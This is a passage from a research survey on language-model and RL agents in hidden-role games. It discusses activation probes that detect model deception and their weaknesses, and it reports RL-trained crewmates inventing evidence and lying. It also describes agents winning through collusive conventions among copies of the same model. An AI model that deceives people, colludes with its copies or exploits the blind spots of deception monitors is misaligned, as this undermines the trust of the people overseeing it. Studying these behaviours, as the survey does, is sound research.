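A detector that uses a model's activations may detect deception that a reader of the transcript would miss. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on a dataset in which prompts told a model to pretend to be dishonest, and tested them on other data, including their Among Us games. The probes consistently had an AUROC above 95 per cent, even when given only the deceptive statement without the reasoning before it. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

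Such a probe can still raise many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of deceptive statements and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 96 per cent. If one statement in ten is deceptive, the probe will flag 90 deceptive and 90 honest statements out of 1,000, so half of its flags will be wrong.

It is also uncertain what the probe detects. An impostor's prompt instructs the model to hide its role, much as the training prompts instructed the model to be dishonest. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character, even when its latest statement is true. The data in *Telling FIBS* can be used to test this, because they include impostors who say nothing false and crewmates who lie. Among these players, a probe that detects lies should flag only the crewmates, while one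 that detects the role should flag only the impostors. However, the lying crewmates had been given an added instruction to lie, so a probe might respond to that instruction instead.

The Among Us sandbox also rates models on deception. If such a rating depends only on how often impostors win, it is open to Mirakhor's objection that impostors can win by means other than deception.

### Playing a part

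In all of these studies, the rules make concealment part of the impostor's role, and the prompt tells the model to play that role. Critics can therefore object that a good performance shows skill at permitted deception but not whether the model tends to deceive people who haven't agreed to a game. Crewmates rarely lied in *Telling FIBS*, which suggests that models lie because of their role and not out of a general habit. This gives the objection limited support, because crewmates usually have little to gain from lying.

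These studies still measure skill at deception, because a model with permission to lie may contradict itself under questioning or fail to anticipate what its listeners will conclude. It also needs a plan. The rules of Blood on the Clocktower allow an evil player to arrange his own execution, but Alex had to recognise when that would help, even if the model had read about similar tricks in advice for human players.

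This reply justifies using the tests to measure skill, but not to draw conclusions about what models will do elsewhere. Kao and colleagues argue from their Mafia results that deployed agents need stronger safeguards. Those results are evidence about how hard a deceptive agent might be to catch, but not about how likely an agent is to deceive. Investigating that would require testing whether models deceive even when they can succeed honestly or have been told not to lie.

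Low deception scores are ambiguous too, because a model that plays poorly may still be able to deceive. Mirakhor reports that without the prepared alibis and the filter, impostors sometimes confessed to their kills. They may have lost track of what they were supposed to hide, or their earlier training to be honest may have made them reluctant to lie even in a game.

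## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to read and influence other players?

The language models in the last two sections played from prompts, without training in the game. Researchers have also trained language models by having them play and rewarding wins, correct guesses about roles or changes in other players' votes. What the models learn depends heavily on which of these researchers reward.

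### Choosing among a model's own suggestions

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Zelai Xu and colleagues first showed that a language model can reason correctly and still act badly. They had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. Every time, it concluded that it should choose at random, yet it clearly favored rock, which an opponent could exploit by always playing paper.

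Their Werewolf agent therefore divides the work between a language model and a small network. The language model guesses each player's role, rates how much to trust each player, and proposes three possible actions, such as three different speeches. The network then chooses one. Reinforcement learning trains only the network, mostly on wins and losses, with small extra rewards for events such as voting for a werewolf.

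Training made some of the agent's choices less predictable. On the first night, when werewolves have no information about the villagers' roles, an untrained agent favoured killing Player 0, which a doctor could learn to expect. The trained agent spread its choices almost evenly. In games with six people, it won about as often as a person in the same seat. On the village side, the agent won 36 per cent of the time and the person 38 per cent. As a werewolf, the agent won 67 per cent of the time and the person 66 per cent.

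These results provide little evidence about whether training improves beliefs, because the part of the agent that guessed roles was never trained. When the researchers removed the trained network, the village side's win rate fell from 30 to 23 per cent. Also asking for one action instead of three left it at 22 per cent, and then removing the role guesses lowered it to 16. The guesses, which came from a prompt, therefore raised the win rate about as much as the training did. The main experiments measured wins and choices of action, so they don't show how often the guesses were right.

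### Reducing speech to a few options

The same group later trained the language model too. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, had Llama 3 8B play 1,000 games and propose three statements at each turn. A program sorted the statements into groups with similar meanings. A werewolf's statements started in three groups, one of which contained claims to be the seer or the doctor. With so few options, the researchers could use counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind DeepRole, to work out which kinds of statement served each role best. They then trained the model to prefer those statements and repeated the whole process. (The paper says it favours statements with lower regret, but by its own formula higher regret marks the better action, so this may be a slip in the description.)

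This time the researchers measured beliefs, by having the agents name the other players' roles before each vote. The village side's accuracy was 60 per cent after one round of training, 67 after two and 73 after three, compared with 28 per cent for an ordinary villager guessing at random. Over 100 games per version, the village side's win rate rose from 18 to 27 per cent, which could be luck. The werewolves' win rate rose from 54 to 73 per cent, which is less likely to be luck.

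Accuracy therefore improved without any reward for naming roles, although a correct vote earned 20 points, compared with 300 for a win. But the villagers may have improved because they had a better seer to listen to, rather than because they became better at inference, since the whole village side in each test came from the same round of training. In later rounds, the seer learned to accuse a werewolf directly after finding one and to ask all the villagers to vote together. A villager who simply believed such a seer would name more roles correctly. Giving all three versions the same recorded games and comparing their guesses would show whether the villagers themselves had improved.

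The werewolves' statements also changed with training. One early group of statements, in which werewolves accidentally revealed their role, disappeared. Later groups included invented seer results and attempts to defend a partner. Xu and colleagues take the growing number of groups as a sign of richer strategy, but their program adds a group every round, so the number would have grown anyway. The disappearance of the accidental confessions is better evidence that the werewolves learned to conceal their role.

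### A reward for listening and a reward for speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of rewarding wins, beliefs and influence more clearly. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues at Stanford trained RWKV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a text version of Among Us. The game has four crewmates, one impostor and a few rooms, and each survivor speaks twice per meeting, in at most 20 tokens. Before the discussion and after every message, the program measures the probability that each crewmate would vote for each player.

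The first addition to ordinary reinforcement learning is a listening loss:

listening loss = −ln P(vote for the true impostor)

This loss is the log score with its sign reversed. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss resembles the role-prediction loss in Hidden Agenda, except that the model's belief about a player is its probability of voting for that player, not a separate output. A better belief therefore leads directly to a better vote.

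The second addition is a speaking reward. Suppose Ana is the impostor, and Ben, Chloe and Dov put the probability that she is at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, a total of 0.9. Ben says he saw her leave the room where the body was. If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the total rises to 1.4 and Ben receives a reward of 0.5. The impostor's speaking reward has the opposite sign, so if Ana then accuses Dov and the total falls to 1.1, she receives 0.3. Like the deception bonus in Rescue the General, this rewards the impostor for making others less suspicious, but it uses the listeners' actual probabilities instead of an estimate.

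Sarkar and colleagues trained versions with different parts of this method and tested them with the impostor and one crewmate held fixed.

| Crewmates' training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Won less than 20% of games, even with a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Reinforcement learning on the game's reward | Clearly better than no training, but about half the full method's win rate |
| Listening loss only | Learned to identify impostors, but not which actions or messages help |
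| Reinforcement learning and listening loss | Large further improvement |
| Full method, with the speaking reward | Highest win rate, by a fairly small margin |

Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the crewmates to identify the impostor. It even removed that ability from a model trained with the listening loss, which soon voted for every player with equal probability once it was rewarded only through the game. The speaking reward added little, possibly because models that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions.

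The listening loss taught the models something about roles, but they may have learned only simple inferences. Training with that loss alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.20 to 0.62. After one death, a crewmate guessing at random among the three other survivors would be right a third of the time. A model with 169 million parameters reached 0.60, and one with 7 billion reached 0.65. The larger model would probably have had a bigger advantage if the task required elaborate reasoning about other players' motives. Much of the accuracy may come from clues such as who was near the body.

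The full method also taught crewmates to lie. They often invented evidence against the true impostor because it persuaded the others. The speaking reward encourages this, since it depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, not on whether the message is true. An invented sighting misleads the others about what happened even as it helps them identify the impostor.

When the researchers trained crewmates and impostors against each other over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent. The impostors copied the way crewmates talked and accused innocent players in return, sometimes successfully. Untrained impostors also did this to a lesser extent when they faced strong crewmates, so some of the behaviour came from language models' tendency to imitate the preceding conversation.

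The crewmates also found ways to win without working out roles. In some runs where they all learned together, they stayed silent in meetings and voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. In others, they all waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but an impostor who knew about them could easily win. Like the password in the earlier Werewolf experiments, they depend on every teammate following the same rule. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by including one crewmate whose behaviour stayed fixed during training.

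### Why a win teaches so little

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested outcome-only reward on six games. The one player being trained received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, and its role changed from game to game. The other players were language models that did not learn. The table shows the approximate average rewards from the paper, which are equivalent to win rates.

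| Game | Start | Peak | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | – | 0.88 | 0.38 | – |
| One Night Werewolf | – | – | Close to start | 0.52 |
| Avalon | 0.23 | – | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Secret Hitler | – | – | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Spyfall | – | – | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outcome-only reward does not reliably teach these games. They call Secret Hitler the clearest success, but its final win rate is almost the same as its average, so the result may mostly reflect an easier game. Some of the instability may be chance. Several of the peaks and end points are close to eighths, as they would be if each were an average over eight games. An unchanging agent with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least seven out of eight about one time in ten, and three or fewer about one time in six. The rise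 to 0.88 and the fall to 0.38 in Werewolf therefore don't prove that the agent learned a good strategy and then lost it.

Winning is a poor teacher because of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a result. The researchers used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which plays a group of comparable games and scores each one against the others:

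advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a villager's side has a 55 per cent chance of winning if he votes for a werewolf and a 45 per cent chance if he doesn't. If the side wins half of its games, everything the villager said or did gets an advantage of +1 in a won game and −1 in a lost one. A correct vote then gets +0.1 on average and a wrong one −0.1. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 800 games, and the same is true of every other useful habit the villager might learn. Now suppose the reward is instead 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, and half the votes are correct. Each correct vote would then get an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever happened in the rest of the game.

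Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates lost the ability to identify impostors partly because winning also depends on how the other players vote, so a crewmate can vote correctly and lose or vote wrongly and win. Xu and colleagues' latent-space method can learn more from outcomes because it considers only a few kinds of statement and compares the results of trying different ones from the same point in the game.

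Zhang and colleagues repeated the Avalon experiment with the trained player always in the same role, still rewarding only wins. The Assassin improved clearly and steadily, but Merlin, the ordinary good player and the ordinary evil player did not. Once good has completed three missions, the result depends only on whether the Assassin correctly guesses who Merlin is, so rewarding a win is the same as rewarding a correct belief.

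The Assassin's messages also became much shorter. It learned to agree briefly during the missions and focus on the final guess. This suggests that it learned which decision mattered, but the researchers report the Assassin's wins, not how often it named Merlin correctly. Its opponents were also fixed language models, so it may have learned to recognize a habit that gives Merlin away when one of those models plays him. A Merlin that was also learning could drop that habit.

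### Rewarding correct beliefs

Zhang and colleagues next gave models part of a game's record and rewarded them for identifying players' hidden sides. The models labelled each player as good or evil in Avalon and named the werewolves in Werewolf.

| Model | Avalon, early to late in training | Werewolf, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
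| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Unfinished | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Scores improved in every completed run. In four further Werewolf runs with different random seeds, the score rose by 15 to 36 percentage points. The Avalon scores should be compared with a base rate of 60 per cent, the accuracy of labelling everyone good in a five-player game. Qwen2.5-7B started below that level and ended well above it, but the other three models ended only 9 to 11 points above it.

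The paper says DeepSeek-7B's Avalon curve is a placeholder for an unfinished run. In earlier runs, the reward had made the model better at spotting evil players but worse at recognising good ones, so the researchers started again with a reward for plain accuracy. The evidence for the paper's claim that belief reward works in Avalon therefore comes from four models. The paper also lists Llama 3.1 8B among the models studied, but its results discuss DeepSeek-7B instead.

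More interesting is how the beliefs changed during a game. The researchers followed Qwen2.5-7B through successive Avalon missions and Werewolf days.

| Point in the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 (accuracy) | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 (accuracy) | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 (F1) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
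| Werewolf, day 2 (F1) | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 (F1) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model's guesses got worse as evidence accumulated, but after training they were much better later in the game than at the start. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that training taught the model to track beliefs.

Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Fewer players are alive on later days, which makes guessing easier. Naming two players at random gives an average F1 of 0.33 if two of the six other players are werewolves, and 0.50 if two of four are. That could explain some of the difference between days after training, but not the improvement on day 3 from 0.34 to 0.75. The untrained model may also have had trouble with long transcripts and more often failed to give a usable answer. Training could have fixed that without improving its reasoning about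 roles. Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the largest gains came late in the game, but late transcripts are also the longest. Scoring only the usable answers would help settle the question.

### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues studied influence by training a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. During the discussion, the model chose an innocent player as its target. Its reward depended on whether the other players voted for that target rather than the werewolf.

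In a second task, the model read the state of an Avalon game and a proposed team, then wrote one message for or against the team. The other players voted on the team before and after reading the message. The reward depended mainly on whether the second vote went the way the model had argued, and partly on how many players switched to that side.

The table shows the gains from the first 20 training steps to the last 20, in percentage points.

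| Model | Minion: votes for its target | Minion: votes kept off the werewolf | Minion: its side's wins | Avalon: team vote goes the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

The first column is weak evidence of influence because the Minion chose its own target. It could have earned more reward by noticing whom the others already suspected and joining in, without persuading anybody. The second column is more convincing because joining in wouldn't by itself keep votes off the werewolf. DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B made substantial gains on that measure, and the other three models made small ones. In four repeat runs, Qwen2.5-7B's gain in votes for its target ranged from 7 to 26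 points.

The Avalon task provides better evidence because it compares the same players' votes before and after the message. Voting twice can change some votes regardless of the message, but that effect would also have been present at the start of training. All five models improved, and the other players became more likely to follow them.

The models didn't improve equally at reading and influencing other players. DeepSeek-7B gained the least from training to identify werewolves, but it learned to steer votes better than any other model. The Minion already knows who the werewolf is, so it needs to predict others' reactions more than infer roles.

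The Minion's training comes close to training a model to deceive. It rewarded messages for leading other players to vote for someone innocent, presumably by making them suspect that player. But the researchers measured only votes and not what the players believed. Some players may have followed the Minion to stay with the group, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have succeeded through repetition, confidence or weaknesses of particular listeners.

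### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of reward in complete games. One model controlled every player on a side, and each player saw only what its own role allowed. The reward was

R = a × reading + b × influence + c × game events − penalties

where a, b and c are weights. Reading measures how well the players identified hidden roles, and influence measures whether others voted as a player intended. The penalties are for badly formatted answers and for illegally revealing private information.

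They first prompted the models to use these two skills, without any training. In Werewolf, asking for both raised the good side's win rate by 3 to 13 percentage points for all five models. (Prompting can be effective, as Arya and colleagues won their contest with a Mafia agent that used no reinforcement learning.) Asking only for influence lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while asking for both raised it to 34. The researchers suggest that a player who persuades others without sound beliefs about roles can unite the village against the wrong player.

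Training brought much larger gains. The win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from about 10 to at least 95 in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. The researchers emphasise that winning was not part of the reward, but the game events they rewarded could include voting out an opponent, and the village wins by voting out every werewolf. The reward was therefore much closer to a reward for winning than their description suggests, though it came earlier and for smaller steps.

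The win rate and role-reading scores also diverged in the nine-player game. Role-reading scores rose at first but then became less steady, while the win rate and the influence score continued to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inference may have become noisier or more selective. Alternatively, the village may have won more because its players had learned to vote together. Six players who all vote for the same suspect can beat a divided group even if none of them is much better at identifying werewolves.

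The trained village played 100 games against each of nine models playing the werewolves, as a test of whether the skills it learned in the nine-player game carried over to unfamiliar opponents.

| Werewolves played by | Village wins | Role F1 | Votes that followed the player's intention | Werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.638 | 72.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.643 | 62.5% | 84.7% |
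| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 0.572 | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 0.599 | 67.8% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 0.606 | 62.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.577 | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 0.596 | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.554 | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 0.523 | 58.3% | 62.1% |

The village won most of its games against every opponent, so it hadn't just learned the weaknesses of one. It is less clear how much of this success came from training, because no untrained village played against the same nine models. The F1 scores are moderate. If three of the nine players are werewolves, a villager who names three others at random would average an F1 of 0.375.

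Villages won more often against opponents whose roles they identified more accurately, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the nine models. This doesn't show that accurate beliefs caused the wins, because a werewolf side that plays better overall would lower both the village's accuracy and its win rate.

A more serious problem is that every villager was a copy of the same trained model, so most of the votes that "followed" a player could have come from its own copies. The villagers might also have recognised one another by their way of speaking and suspected anyone who sounded different. This strategy would work against all nine opponents, because none of them was the trained model. It would be a subtler version of the silent crewmates' convention, which Sarkar and colleagues prevented by holding one teammate fixed. The moderate F1 scores suggest that the villagers did not have a perfect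 signal, but they could still have used a partial one. Researchers could check by mixing trained and untrained villagers, or by having the trained model play the werewolves as well.

### Who rated the games?

Zhang and colleagues also report human ratings of complete nine-player games, each scored from 1 to 5. Raters saw the roles, discussions, votes and private reasoning, but didn't know whether the villagers were trained.

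| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

The paper says that all 178 ratings came from invited human participants, but other passages suggest that a language model supplied some of them. The researchers refer to a "scalable evaluator". They also repeated the analysis without games in which the werewolves' model, Qwen3.7-Plus, overlapped with the "evaluator model family", a term that wouldn't apply to human raters. The scalable evaluation covered 148 games in 74 pairs. If a model rated each game once, only 30 of the 178 ratings could have come from people.

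Even if people supplied all the ratings, the scores would not be independent of winning, because raters could see who won. The instructions told them not to give high scores for a victory alone, but good decisions are easier to recognise when they turn out well. The trained villagers remained below the middle of the scale on every quality. The improvement in human-like play could be due to chance (p = 0.067), and the trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

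### Outside the game

None of these experiments tests whether the training improves a model's performance on belief tasks outside hidden-role games. In one common belief task, someone puts an object in one place and leaves the room, another person moves it, and the model has to say where the first person will look. A model trained on Werewolf might do better on this task if it learned to track what each person knows, or no better if it learned only how werewolves tend to vote.

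Tests of generalisation have so far stayed much closer to the training conditions. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of crewmates, and the training methods ranked in roughly the same order. Zhang and colleagues changed the opponents but did not include GPT-6 Astra, the model that sacrificed the Baron in Patel's tests. They note that success against other language models doesn't establish success against people, who may interpret confidence or uncertainty differently. An intermediate test would be to train a model to name roles in Avalon and then score its beliefs in Secret Hitler, which has different roles and rules.

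## How do hidden-role games compare with purely competitive games?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubted that two-player zero-sum games could keep teaching agents about one another for long. A related claim is that hidden-role games demand more inference about other players than games such as poker and Stratego do. It rests on four premises:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can secure a certain average result without knowing anything about its particular opponent.
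2. Talk is worthless in such a game, because whatever helps one player hurts the other.
3. In a hidden-role game, a player's result depends on finding its teammates.
4. Talk can be informative in a hidden-role game, because some speakers want the same thing as the listener, but the listener has to work out which ones.

If all four premises are true, an agent trained only to win has more reason to track other players when it can't see their roles.

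### Playing safe against one opponent

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to choose rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against this mixture, an opponent who always chooses rock loses one point to paper 40 per cent of the time and wins two points from scissors 20 per cent of the time, and so averages zero. An opponent who always chooses paper or always scissors also averages zero. A player who uses the mixture therefore breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows about it.

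A player can sometimes do better than break even. Against someone who always chooses rock, an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors still averages zero, while paper wins a point every time. So an agent can gain by modelling its opponent in a purely competitive game too, but it doesn't have to do so to be safe.

The same guarantee means that talking before play can't help either of two good players. Suppose one can secure an average of v points and the other −v. Each can ignore what the other says and still secure that average, and because their results must add up to zero, neither can get more. A bluff in poker differs from talk because the bluffer has to bet chips and may lose them.

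### Friends among strangers

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and don't bind anyone. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can inform a listener if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, and that it conveys less the more their interests differ. The listener in their model knows how far the speaker's interests differ from his own, whereas a listener in a hidden-role game has to infer this.

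Suppose a villager must vote for either Chloe or Dov, one of whom is the werewolf. Ben knows which, and names one of them. If Ben is on the village side, he names the werewolf. If he is the werewolf's ally, he wants the villager to choose wrongly. A villager who gives Ben a 0.75 probability of being on the village side should follow his advice, and will be right three times in four. If that probability is 0.4, Ben can make his advice useless by naming the innocent player five times in six whenever he is the werewolf's ally. The player he names is then the werewolf with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.5, so the villager has learned nothing. The usefulness of Ben's advice therefore depends on how likely he is to be on the villager's side, whereas two poker players already know they are opponents.

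Hidden roles create a need to infer who one's teammates are only if something gives the roles away. In Braverman and colleagues' model, the mafia imitates citizens perfectly, so the citizens have nothing to infer from. A good team can also secure a value in the equilibrium that Carminati and colleagues define, much as a poker player can, but only if all its members follow the same plan. A player who joins a table of strangers can't arrange that alone.

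Players also lose this individual guarantee in games with three or more players, even when everyone knows who is on which side. A Nash equilibrium doesn't protect each player there, because two opponents may both change their play in ways that hurt the third. Brown and colleagues prove their results only for two-player zero-sum games, although they note that the program Pluribus beat elite humans at poker with more than two players. Some of the differences between Werewolf and two-player poker may therefore come from the number of players.

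### What a poker program believes

An agent can play an equilibrium strategy without modelling its opponent, but it may need beliefs to calculate that strategy. ReBeL, the poker program of Brown and colleagues, uses a public belief state, which combines everything both players have seen with the probabilities an outsider should give to each player's possible hands.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On his turn, a player announces the probability that he would fold, call or raise with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee checks the player's real card and picks an action according to the announced probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card the player might hold. Neither player has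 private information in this version, but the best strategy is the same as in the original game. A program can therefore search it much as a chess program searches a board, with 104 probabilities (52 for each player) as part of the position.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a smaller example with three cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players hold different cards from a jack, a queen and a king. The first player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bets one time in three with the jack. If he doesn't bet, an outsider should give him a 0.4 probability of holding the jack, 0.6 for the queen and 0 for the king. The second player then holds the jack with probability 0.3, the queen with 0.2 and the king with 0.5. If the first player had used a different strategy, the same action would have led to different probabilities, and the position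 would have had a different value. A network given only the fact that he hadn't bet could not estimate that value.

ReBeL calculates these beliefs with Bayes' rule rather than learning to form them, assuming that both players' strategies are known. Through self-play, it learns how much each possible hand is worth in a given public belief state. It searches a few actions ahead with counterfactual regret minimisation, using a network to estimate values at the edge of the search. It then adds the results to the network's training data, moves to one of the positions at the edge, and searches again from there.

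DeepRole's 60 probabilities serve the same purpose in Avalon, with roles in place of cards. The two programs differ more in how they trained. DeepRole's networks trained on positions with random beliefs, as the networks of DeepStack, an earlier poker program, had done. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. In their own poker tests, a network that trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. The method may have harmed DeepRole much less because Avalon has so few role assignments.

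Against a real opponent, ReBeL has no access to the other player's strategy, so it can't calculate the correct probabilities. It assumes that the opponent plays as ReBeL would, but an opponent could exploit this assumption if ReBeL relied on it too much. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the search might estimate that the opponent chooses rock 40.01 per cent of the time and paper 39.99 per cent. The best reply to that mixture is to choose paper every time, but an opponent who foresaw this would choose scissors. ReBeL avoids the problem by picking a random round of its search and assuming that both players follow the strategies from that round. Brown and colleagues prove that, on average, this comes close to equilibrium play even when the opponent does something else.

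ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.) The standard deviation of that estimate is 0.069, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the victory is poor evidence that ReBeL can read people, because it would have interpreted the same bets the same way whoever had made them.

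### Stratego with and without a belief model

Public belief states become impractical when there are too many hidden possibilities. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did without both search and explicit beliefs. Their agent, DeepNash, learned by self-play. In games with hidden information, two learners can chase each other in circles, because each change by one makes a different reply best for the other. To prevent this, the researchers changed an agent's reward to

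r − η × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) + η × ln(σ(b) / σ₀(b))

where r is the game's own reward, π(a) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to its action a, and σ(b) is the probability that the opponent's policy gives to action b. The policies π₀ and σ₀ are fixed references, and η sets the strength of the change. An agent loses reward when it takes an action that it now favours more than its reference policy does, and gains when its opponent does so. This makes the learners settle instead of circling. The policies they settle on become the new references, and the process repeats. In games where both players make a single simultaneous choice, this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

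DeepNash's network receives the last 40 moves and a record of which types each opposing piece could still be. Like DeepRole's check for impossible assignments, the record rules out types a piece can't be, but it doesn't give the probability of each remaining type. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website where some of the strongest Stratego players compete, and reached third place in its rankings.

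DeepNash's choices still depended on what its opponent knew. In one game it had lost two strong pieces, a 7 and an 8, yet it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. Several of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed, while all of DeepNash's remaining pieces were still hidden. In another game it chose not to capture a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. It also bluffed by chasing an 8 with a Scout, a much lower-ranked piece, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with his Spy, a weak piece that can beat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

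Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. The bluff is still a stronger case of learned deception than the hiding Impostor in Hidden Agenda. The Scout could win that fight only because the opponent mistook it for something else, and DeepNash's training rewarded winning without any bonus for misleading. But a good Stratego player must sometimes move Scouts as they would move a 10, or the moves would reveal which pieces are which. DeepNash may have learned only to be unpredictable, and its human opponent may have been misled by expecting more predictable play. One selected game can't settle this. It also can't show whether the network holds anything like a probability for each piece, though a probe could test for that.

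The newer Stratego system does have a separate belief model. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy by self-play without one, then trained a second network on the finished policy's games to predict the true types of the opponent's hidden pieces. This network predicts the pieces one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn, for instance, that the opponent's Spy can't be in two places. It can therefore represent beliefs about whole arrangements, which matter for the same reason that beliefs about pairs of evil players matter in Avalon.

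During a game, the system, Ataraxos, uses the belief network to sample possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It then simulates 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves under these arrangements to test candidate moves, and shifts its policy towards the moves that turned out well. Searching deeper and with more continuations made it stronger, which suggests that the beliefs were accurate enough to be useful.

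Ataraxos is therefore evidence that beliefs help a player choose moves, but it is not evidence that training to win produces those beliefs. Its belief network learned from the true answers, as the role predictor in Hidden Agenda did, and only after the policy had finished learning.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match lasted three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Its belief network modeled how Ataraxos itself would have arranged and moved the pieces. A player can evidently be superhuman at Stratego without learning anything about its opponent, as the premise about safe play implies.

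In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a two-player strategy game in which neither player can see everything the other does. The agent's reward depended only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

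Outcome-only reward has worked much less reliably for language models in hidden-role games than for agents in purely competitive games, but the comparison is unfair. An agent in a two-player game can't lose because of a teammate's mistakes. The competitive agents also trained far longer. Ataraxos played 163 million games, while Xu and colleagues' Werewolf model played 1,000 in each round of training.

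### Beliefs about pieces, sides and minds

An outsider watching five-player Avalon has 60 role assignments to consider, compared with 10³³ arrangements in Stratego, so the number of hidden possibilities can't be what makes hidden-role games demanding. If hidden roles require more inference about others, the difference must lie in what the players' beliefs are about.

In a purely competitive game, a belief about a hidden card or piece concerns what an opponent can do. An unknown Stratego piece may be a 10 or a Scout, and the player should respond differently to each as it approaches, but in both cases it belongs to someone who wants the player to lose.

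Players in hidden-role games must work out who is on their side, whereas players in two-player poker and Stratego already know they are opponents. A belief about someone's allegiance is a belief about what that person wants, so it can change the meaning of everything they have already done. If a player in Avalon comes to suspect B, then B's earlier vote for a failed team looks worse, and so does B's praise for C. If the player instead decides that B is good, they should read the same vote as a mistake and may start to trust C. The player must also decide whether to help or hinder B.

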